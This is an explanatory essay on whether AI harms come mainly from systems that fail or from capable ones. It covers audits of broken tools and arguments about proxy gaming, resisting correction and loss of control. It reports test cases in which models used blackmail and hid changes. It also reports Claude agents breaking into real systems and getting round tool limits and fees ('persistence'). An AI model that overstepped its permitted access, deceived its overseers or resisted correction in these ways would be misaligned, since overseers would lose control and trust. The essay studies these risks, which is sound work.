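# Why some AI safety researchers fear capable AI more than broken AI

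## The claim in dispute: AI does harm because it does not work

Some people who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI), including many who audit commercial and government software, think it does most of its damage today by not working: it accuses innocent people of fraud, misreads medical images and invents legal citations. Others expect the worst harm from systems that work very well. They include the early AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and safety teams at AI companies. They reason that a more capable system will be more useful to malicious users and harder to correct if its aims are wrong.

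The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Testing, recalls and lawsuits suit a product that fails at its job, but a product that is dangerous because it does its job well could pass the tests.

### Three meanings of "failure"

Between October 2013 and August 2015, an automated system called MIDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential cases of unemployment fraud in Michigan. The state's first review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The agency that ran the system had been badly short of money and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state later admitted that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically, Bridge Michigan reported. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*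 (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of over 20,000 false flags, while Michigan Public (2022) put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. The State of Michigan (2022) later announced a $20 million settlement.

Suppose a criminal asks a capable AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write a program to exploit it. The model finds the weakness, the program runs, and the hospital loses access to its records. The model has done what its user wanted. If the developer had trained it to refuse such requests, that safeguard failed, but the model was still skilled enough to make the attack work.

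A system can also do the wrong task well. This case falls between MIDAS, which could not do its task, and the imagined model, which did a harmful user's task well. For example, a video service that wants satisfied viewers might train its software to maximise viewing time, and the software might do exactly that. Developers of prediction tools run into this problem often enough that *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) warns policymakers that these tools are very sensitive to the exact task in their training data, and that some have disappointed because that task differed slightly from the intended use. Raji and colleagues list a hospital algorithm that put healthier patients ahead of sicker ones among broken products, but it arguably belongs here.

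In this debate, *capability*, or competence, means what a system can do, regardless of how people use it or what it aims at. A *functionality failure* is harm that arises because a deployed system does not do the job it was built or sold to do; MIDAS is a clear example. *Misuse*, which the Center for AI Safety calls malicious use, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A *mistake* is harm that a system causes without knowing that its output would lead to it. Mistakes and functionality failures overlap, but a product that does its job well can still make a mistake.

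*Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the term only when the system does so knowingly. One route to misalignment is *proxy gaming*, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while missing the goal itself, as the video service's software did. An *instrumental goal*, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, is one a system pursues because it helps with another goal. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

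### The functionality assumption

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality," a 2022 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst, is still the fullest statement of the case against broken AI. They criticize what they call the functionality assumption, the unspoken premise that deployed AI systems work. They object that critics of AI share this assumption with vendors, who can be expected to hold it. They borrow Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's sales pitch and then worries about the consequences.

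They find the assumption in some unlikely places. A review of AI ethics guidelines found few that mentioned an AI product might not perform as advertised. Fairness researchers often look for the best tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the unfair version was accurate. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from legally protected groups, but rarely whether it picks good employees. Even the demand that companies explain automated decisions can rest on this assumption, since advice on improving a score is useless if the score is meaningless.

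This matters to them because a product that doesn't work has no benefits for society to weigh against its harms, and so should not be on the market. Whether a product does what its vendor claims is also easier to measure than whether it is ethical, and the law already deals with products that don't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Goods come with an implied warranty that they are fit for ordinary use. Discrimination claims also get easier, because courts consider whether a tool predicts what it is supposed to predict before they consider whether it is too discriminatory. Product liability law was less help, since as of 2022, they wrote, defective software had never led to a verdict under it.

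They call the safety camp's fear of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". They argue that worrying about badly chosen objectives presumes that the industry can make a system carry out any clearly stated objective. If the danger is that AI will work too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". They accept that malicious users of language models pose credible threats, but object that people who dwell on those threats neglect the models' practical limits and the more ordinary hazards of releasing something that doesn't work.

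This charge combines a logical argument with a reading of the technology in 2022. The logic is sound, at least if "work" means being able to do things, because a system with no abilities cannot do harm by being too capable. The reading of the technology was bound to become outdated. It was based mainly on deployed decision tools, such as those that rank patients or flag claimants, and was published some months before the release of ChatGPT. It also treats AI as a single industry with a single level of skill, but MIDAS is weak evidence of what another developer's system can do.

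### Ten ways for a product not to work

Raji and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition of functionality. "Fit for its intended use" fails because some intended uses are impossible. "Does what the vendor promised" fails because the vendor may have promised too little to solve the problem, and "meets stakeholders' expectations" is too broad because it covers nearly every possible ethical complaint. So they classified the ways in which products fail instead. They started with a public database of more than 800 AI and automation controversies, to which journalists contribute, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case by the cause of the failure, then merged and regrouped the tags into ten types in four groups. They illustrated the types with well-known cases from the press and from research.

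| Group | Type | One of the authors' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Software meant to infer criminality from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predictive policing, which needs accurate crime data that nobody has |
| Engineering failures | Design failure | The voice checks in the UK English-test scandal |
| | Implementation failure | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers discarded two-thirds of their records as faulty |
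| | Missing safety features | A Nest smoke detector that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues | A Google search that answered a question about seizures with a list of what not to do |
| | Failure under adversarial attack | Face recognition that 3D-printed masks can fool |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
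| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, which human accountants mostly did by hand |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon's face recognition, which it promoted to police with match settings it later called too low |

The impossible tasks are the clearest cases that better AI would not fix. If faces carry no information about criminality, a better model will not find any. Other cases are failures only in a broad sense. Amazon's product might have worked tolerably for the police at the stricter setting, so the fault lay in how the company sold it. In Las Vegas, the fault lay largely with officers who gave the software bad pictures. In all ten types, somebody relied on a product that did not do what it was supposed to do, which is a broader category than technical incompetence.

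### The English-test scandal

One case cited for this claim has an unusually full public record and is less simple than it looks. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating in an English test that foreign students in Britain could take to support a visa application. Fluent stand-ins sat the speaking test for paying candidates, and staff read out answers to the multiple-choice papers. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that ran the test, then searched its recordings for voices that turned up under more than one candidate's name.

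The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes how ETS classified the tests. Its voice recognition software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged recording. They confirmed the software's match in 58% of cases and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS then reclassified some tests to fit the pattern of results at their test centre. Of the tests taken in Britain, it called 58% "invalid", meaning that it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 39% "questionable", for example because the centre had many invalid results. The 97% for which the case became famous combines these two groups, so it reflects the later checks as well as the software's output and is not a count of proven cheats.

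The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results. For two years it did so without any expert assurance that the voice evidence was sound. ETS had never used voice recognition to detect cheating on this test, and it did not run a pilot or use a control group. An expert for the National Union of Students said the software could have erred in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert estimated that well under 1% of identifications were wrong, partly by using an error rate from a trial on a different ETS test. The auditors noted that neither expert had all the information he wanted.

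By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, around 2,500 of them by force. Courts had heard about 12,500 appeals, and the people appealing had won about 3,600. Many of them won on family or other human rights grounds, so the number of wins does not measure the software's errors. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% the person had proved their innocence, and in 57% the government had failed to prove cheating.

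Raji and colleagues classify the case as a design failure, in which a system was built to catch cheats and not to protect the innocent. But three months before their paper appeared, Upper Tribunal judges had called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" at spotting a repeated voice. Their immigration ruling, *DK and RK* (2022), followed days of expert evidence and cross-examination. They accepted a false positive rate of 1%, or possibly 3%, and saw no proper basis for a higher one. A later panel of the Upper Tribunal agreed in 2024, and the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* now rely on both rulings.

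If the judges are right, this is less an example of a tool that does not work than of a government that acted on a tool before checking it and gave the people it accused few ways to answer. Even the lower error rates would mean some harm, since 1% of the 33,663 invalid British results is roughly 340 tests and 3% is about 1,000. The complaint about the missing protection still holds after the ruling, but the 97% figure is not enough on its own to support the argument.

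### How far the sample reaches

The set of 283 includes only cases in which a technology presented as AI or data-driven failed and that failure caused the reported harm. This selection is useful for studying how products fail, but it cannot show what share of all AI harm comes from failure, because it leaves out harm from systems that worked. Dividing 283 by 800 does not give that share either, because some of the other cases were excluded for not involving AI, and the database contains only cases that journalists happened to notice.

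A press archive probably undercounts misuse, because a person falsely accused by a benefits agency may go to a reporter, while a fraudster whose AI tool worked has every reason to keep quiet. It also cannot include harms that have not happened yet, which are the kind the safety camp fears most. The sample does show that functionality failures are numerous and varied, and that people have lost homes, benefits and liberty because of them. These failures may make up most of today's AI harm, but showing that would take a different study.

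### The argument since 2025

The complaint still applies to newer systems. In April 2026 a US federal appeals court removed a poor defendant's appointed lawyer and denied the lawyer payment, after the lawyer admitted that CoCounsel, an AI research tool from Thomson Reuters, had fabricated quotations and misrepresented what cases held. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) point out in *When the Tool Breaks* that Thomson Reuters had marketed the tool as reliable and that no proceeding named the company. They want courts to hold such vendors strictly liable, which would fill the gap in product liability that Raji and colleagues described four years earlier.

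Raji has continued to raise this concern. In the abstract of her March 2026 talk, *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*, she describes "a growing gap" between what AI systems promise and what they deliver, and proposes independent audits with legal consequences. The abstract does not mention loss of control. Raji had also applied the concern to generative AI, which produces text and images, in a paper with co-authors who included Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and users very often misjudge how these systems will perform in real use. They cite a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people and systems interact.

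They also point out that it is hard to say what the right measurement would be for a generative system, a difficulty that did not arise in the 2022 paper. A fraud detector has one job, so an auditor can check whether it works. Developers often design generative systems to be open-ended, with no fixed list of uses, and the same model can get a legal citation wrong for one user and write working code for the next.

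## Why loss of control and deception are expected to grow with competence

In a 2015 online question session, a teacher of AI told the physicist Stephen Hawking that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI. The teacher thought the real danger was the same as in any complex code, that nobody can predict what it will do in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the worry, but he saw a different danger: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). People who build a hydroelectric dam drown the ants in the valley without hating them.

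The teacher's view resembles that of the critics who worry about broken products. Safety researchers have since developed Hawking's answer into an argument with several steps, some much better supported than others.

### From an imperfect goal to a lost off switch

Developers can rarely train a system on exactly what they want. They train it on something they can measure instead, and the system can do well on that measure without doing what they want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of a system that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but it scored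 more than it could have by racing. The paper calls this proxy gaming and treats it as one way in which AI could "go rogue".

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argues that even a perfectly chosen target might not become the system's goal, because training shapes behaviour and gives developers no way to check what produces it. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food.

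A stronger system is better at exploiting any gap that remains between a rule's wording and its purpose. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio imagines a system with a main goal G and a safety rule S, written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach G under every reading of S, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a plan that satisfies both, as a company's lawyers look for the most profitable way to obey a law. That plan may follow the letter of S but defeat its purpose.

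The more plans a system examines, the more likely it is to find a loophole. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plan in every thousand reaches G through a loophole in S, and that the system examines plans at random. Its chance of having found a loophole is about 1% after ten plans and 63% after a thousand. It will also have found more legitimate plans by then, but G and S as written don't distinguish these from loopholes, so the system will pick whichever plan scores higher on G. A system clever enough to find the loophole may well understand what the people who wrote S meant, but as Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a system can understand what people want and still not do it.

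A system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gain resources. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it no longer exists. In an OpenAI experiment, software agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters out of loose objects, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. Building shelters was an instrumental goal, but a harmless one, very different from seeking power over people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power-seeking mainly from systems with ambitious goals and little supervision.

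Correction becomes an obstacle for the same reason. MIRI argues that a capable system will resist being given a new goal because the change would make it do worse at its current one. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. Nobody thinks the chess program Stockfish has feelings about winning, yet it works around every obstacle its opponent puts up.

Deceiving the people in charge would help such a system, and deception takes skill. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), led by researchers at Peking University, lists three abilities it requires: perceiving the world and oneself, planning, and carrying out the plan. The system also needs an incentive, such as a reward it can earn with a false report, and an opportunity, such as a gap in supervision. The survey counts behaviour as deceptive if it leads others to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, whether or not the system has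 anything like an intention. A chatbot's invented legal citation doesn't qualify, since the chatbot gains nothing from the reader's error. The survey attributes such inventions to a lack of capability, so better models should produce fewer of them while becoming more able to deceive.

The last step is that overseers fall behind. Bengio argues that people might not be able to unplug a dangerous system because software is easy to copy, people may not notice the system becoming more powerful, and those who depend on its services may resist a shutdown. MIRI worries that people will misread the warning signs. It expects the first models that plot against their evaluators to do it badly, so observers may dismiss the behaviour. Developers who train away the visible signs may only hide the behaviour.

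### How far each of them takes it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the argument furthest. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that AI smarter than people at everything would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, divides the case into three premises: such an AI could destroy humanity, it would almost certainly pursue a goal that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer accepts the first premise and compares human plans to contain such an AI to a five-year-old's plans to fool a parent.

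The reviewer also finds that the book barely defends two premises: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. MIRI does defend the first in *The Problem*, where it argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

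Hinton has given lower figures. MIRI quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and as putting the risk above 50% in April 2024. These figures reflect serious worry, but they are too far apart to be much use as estimates.

Bengio's position allows for more kinds of safe AI. He thinks that a slight misalignment becomes more dangerous as the gap in intelligence between a system and its overseers widens. People also have different goals, but most are similar enough in ability to keep one another in check. He writes that specialized systems are "much safer by nature". They make mistakes, but they lack a broad understanding of people and society, so their mistakes are unlikely to lead to loss of control. On this view, a fraud detector like MIDAS can seriously harm thousands of people without making loss of control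 more likely.

Bengio is also fairly confident that developers could build a very intelligent system that only answers questions and has no goals. He worries that someone would then turn it into an agent, a system that acts by itself. Programmers had already done this to ChatGPT with a program called Auto-GPT.

### Bengio's arithmetic

In the same piece, from 2023, Bengio breaks the risk into four probabilities. All of them assume that regulation does not change much.

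- PA is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- PC is the chance that, if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- PD is the chance that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even then.

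The risk is then PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD). The middle term is the chance that at least one of the two triggers occurs. With illustrative values of 0.2 for both PB and PC, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36.

| PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.8% |

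The risk requires capability, so if PA is zero, the risk is zero. Raji and colleagues made this point when they wrote that AI must work before it can work too well. When PA is above zero, the risk also depends on the other terms. Better defences or fewer triggers can cut it to a fraction even when PA is high.

The formula treats the two triggers as independent, which they may not be. A society careless enough to allow one may well allow the other, and if the two always occurred together, the 9% would fall to 5%. Capability could also raise or lower PD, since attackers and defenders would both have better AI. Bengio asks readers to average the result over a range of values, ideally from a poll of experts. That would better reflect the experts' uncertainty, but the inputs would still be guesses.

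### Can anyone test the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their case from evidence. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and predicts what future superintelligent systems will do without predicting anything about earlier ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. When Yudkowsky and Soares do list real misbehaviour, such as blackmail in tests or antisemitic outbursts, the critics reply that it looks human, whereas the theory predicts alien drives.

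They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only act on genes, which don't contain what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every part of a neural network directly. They think this makes the result of training far more predictable. They also see no reason to expect a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which developers can find and fix problems.

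In the comments on Barnett and colleagues, one reader replied that if a behaviour requires great ability, its absence from weaker systems is not reassuring, and that reasoning can justify concern before any experiment does. Another replied that AI could be dangerous without alien preferences, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. The second reply seems right. The first explains why we can learn little from weak systems, but it also concedes much of the complaint, because if no present system could count as evidence against a theory, present systems can't support it either.

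The individual steps of this argument are easier to test than its conclusion. If greater capability does not make models more honest, more capable models should not be reliably more truthful under pressure. If greater capability makes models pursue goals more steadily, the failures of stronger models should become more consistent. And if rules are obstacles to a goal, we should expect agents to sometimes work around them.

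### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty separately from knowledge. It compares a model's answers to neutral questions, which show what it takes to be true, with its answers to prompts that pressure it to lie. No model tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, factual accuracy rose closely with the computing power used in training, with a rank correlation of 87.3% (100% would mean that the two orderings matched exactly), but models trained with more computing power still tended to state falsehoods under pressure.

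This is good evidence that knowing more doesn't automatically make a model honest. It doesn't show that deception increases with capability, and the models tested are now well behind the best. The pressure to lie also came from the prompt, so a model that lied may have been too obedient rather than pursuing its own aim.

Tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come closer to what some safety researchers fear. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes earlier simulations in which leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and newer ones in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

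Anthropic now believes that the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This explanation fits poorly with the theory of instrumental goals, because it suggests the models were closer to imitating a villain than to working out that survival would serve their goals. It does fit Barnett and colleagues' view that AI misbehaviour is recognisably human, and the improvement fits their confidence that problems can be found and fixed. But a more competent model could also do more damage when acting on an imitated motive, and good results on a well-known test may not carry over to a new situation.

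### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

A system that loses the thread halfway through a plan would make a poor conspirator. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether stronger models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

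Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is erratic.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, among others. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. Even on a single question, when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, its errors were more erratic, though its accuracy was about the same. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In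 a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. The larger networks improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving towards it steadily.

The paper concludes that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This conclusion directly challenges MIRI's claim that long tasks require relentless pursuit of a goal.

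However, incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its incoherence 25%. A larger model with 0.05 of each has an incoherence of 50%, although its variance is half as large. An AI that can complete a long task has kept its variance low enough to finish. Averaging several answers reduced variance in the experiments, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

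The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the objective closely matched what people wanted. They worry that where the objective is badly chosen, consistent error would dominate as models improve. Their results therefore weaken the case for worrying about hidden, stable goals more than the case for worrying about models exploiting loopholes, and they recommend more research on proxy gaming.

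### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that released models have. The people who set up the tests made the first mistake, but it led to break-ins because the models were capable enough to carry them out.

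Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models stuck to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide the evidence. But when researchers edited the transcript of a session to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its targets were real, it still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly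 less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The cases Anthropic describes in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This is close to Bengio's case of a goal G that is hard to reach under a rule S, and is the best real-world support for that step of the argument. But Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the cases, which is the sort of remedy an engineer would suggest for a faulty product. These examples also can't show whether stronger models do this more often than weaker ones.

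Anthropic also missed one of the four break-ins when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. The break-in happened in January, and staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

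## Misuse, and why AI companies' safety teams set mistakes aside

If a criminal asks an AI model for help with an attack and the model gets the instructions wrong, the error protects the target. Misuse does harm only if the system is good enough to be useful. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that a misused system may work just as its developers designed it. The argument from misuse assumes only that some people want to do great harm and can't yet do it, so it doesn't need a theory about what goals an AI system might form.

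### A larger pool of attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of misuse with Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In March 1995 its members released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that there will always be people with such aims, and that AI could give them better tools.

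They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. In their view, the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of such people. If AI assistants gave those skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk would grow by the same factor.

The arithmetic behind this premise is sound as long as the risk is small. Suppose each of N people has the same independent chance p of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when that product is small. If p were one in ten million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly risk would be 0.3% with 30,000 people, about 3% with 300,000, and about 26% with 3 million.

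The assumption that p is the same for everyone is doubtful. Newcomers who learned from an AI assistant might be more likely to mean harm, since some would have sought the skill for that purpose, but they would be less likely to succeed because they would lack laboratory practice. The 30,000 people in the present pool also have access to equipment and materials as well as the skill. If AI gave 3 million people the skill but only one in twenty could get the equipment and materials, the pool would grow to 150,000, five times its present size rather than a hundred.

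Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design AI system to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The small change yielded a startling amount of expertise, but someone would still have to make and release one of the chemicals to use it as a weapon.

Society also has ways to stop people who do have the skill. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that police intercept some attacks and the threat of prison deters others. They worry that AI could weaken both protections by helping attackers avoid surveillance and by changing faster than laws can. It could also do work that attackers now need accomplices for. But they think AI might also help the police, and they expect the risk to rise most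 where AI helps attackers much more than defenders.

### What defenders gain

Computer security shows this contest most clearly so far, because attackers and defenders already use AI. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

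Finding flaws is only part of defence, however. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A successful break-in confirms that an attacker's program has worked. Defence often has no such signal, and a bad automatic fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step.

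At that time nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in patches. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so this doesn't show how much the total has grown. The agency also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get, and that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

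This supports the claim that misuse grows with capability, but Hendrycks and colleagues stress the danger of new people acquiring rare skills. Here the gain came from doing known things faster and at greater scale, and it isn't clear that new people acquiring rare skills contributed. Biology could be worse for defenders, because software companies can send a patch to millions of machines, but people can't be protected from a new virus so quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that omicron, a variant of COVID-19, infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

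### Accidents on the Center's own list

Misuse is one of four sources of catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. "AI race" refers to the competitive pressure that could push companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. "Rogue AIs" covers the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Bengio fear. "Organizational risks" are accidents, with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as precedents.

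None of those disasters happened because a machine worked too well. The Center for AI Safety's AI equivalents include a laboratory that accidentally leaks a dangerous model, neglects safety research or silences worried staff. So even the Center, one of the main sources of the case for fearing capable AI, doesn't attribute every catastrophe to a system working too well. Capability still matters to these accidents, since a leaked model that can do very little would do little harm. Grey and Segerie give accidents a smaller role, treating them, like corporate indifference, as an "amplifier" that makes other kinds of risk more likely and more severe.

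### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues' April 2025 paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort its risks largely by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because the remedies differ.

In misuse, the user intends the harm. For example, a hacker might get an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does something its developer didn't want, such as giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass its overseers' checks. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that harm will follow. An AI agent running a power grid might cause a power cut by overloading a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations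 and AI systems, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. An example would be a race in which rival developers all cut their safety testing to keep up.

Google DeepMind's researchers define what a system "knows" very broadly. They include any reason for an output that researchers could in principle find in the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned. A chatbot has made a mistake if it jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Some products that Raji and colleagues would call broken thus count as misaligned, and the DeepMind researchers do work on those. They leave out harm the system couldn't foresee.

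AI companies' safety teams set mistakes aside because a mistake has no adversary behind it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a system responds dangerously to one input in a million. The problem has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 ordinary uses. But an attacker will search for that input and use it repeatedly, and a misaligned system might do the same. Testing on ordinary cases is therefore much weaker evidence of how a system will behave when someone is looking for inputs that make it fail.

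Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, because mistakes involve no adversary. They suggest staged releases, separate checks on an AI system's actions, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme. They also suggest making AI more capable. Although this makes misuse more dangerous, they expect it to make mistakes rarer, a prediction that needs its own evidence.

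All of this concerns only severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". MIDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and even that falls far short of this threshold. They say that other risks matter too, but that severe ones need a different approach because waiting for them to happen first is too dangerous. They also set structural risks aside, arguing that these often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply. Their choice of subject therefore doesn't answer the claim that broken systems do most of today's damage.

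### Are AI mistakes like human mistakes?

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because, they argue, existing safety practices have historically made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They admit that this is partly because they set the bar for severe harm so high.

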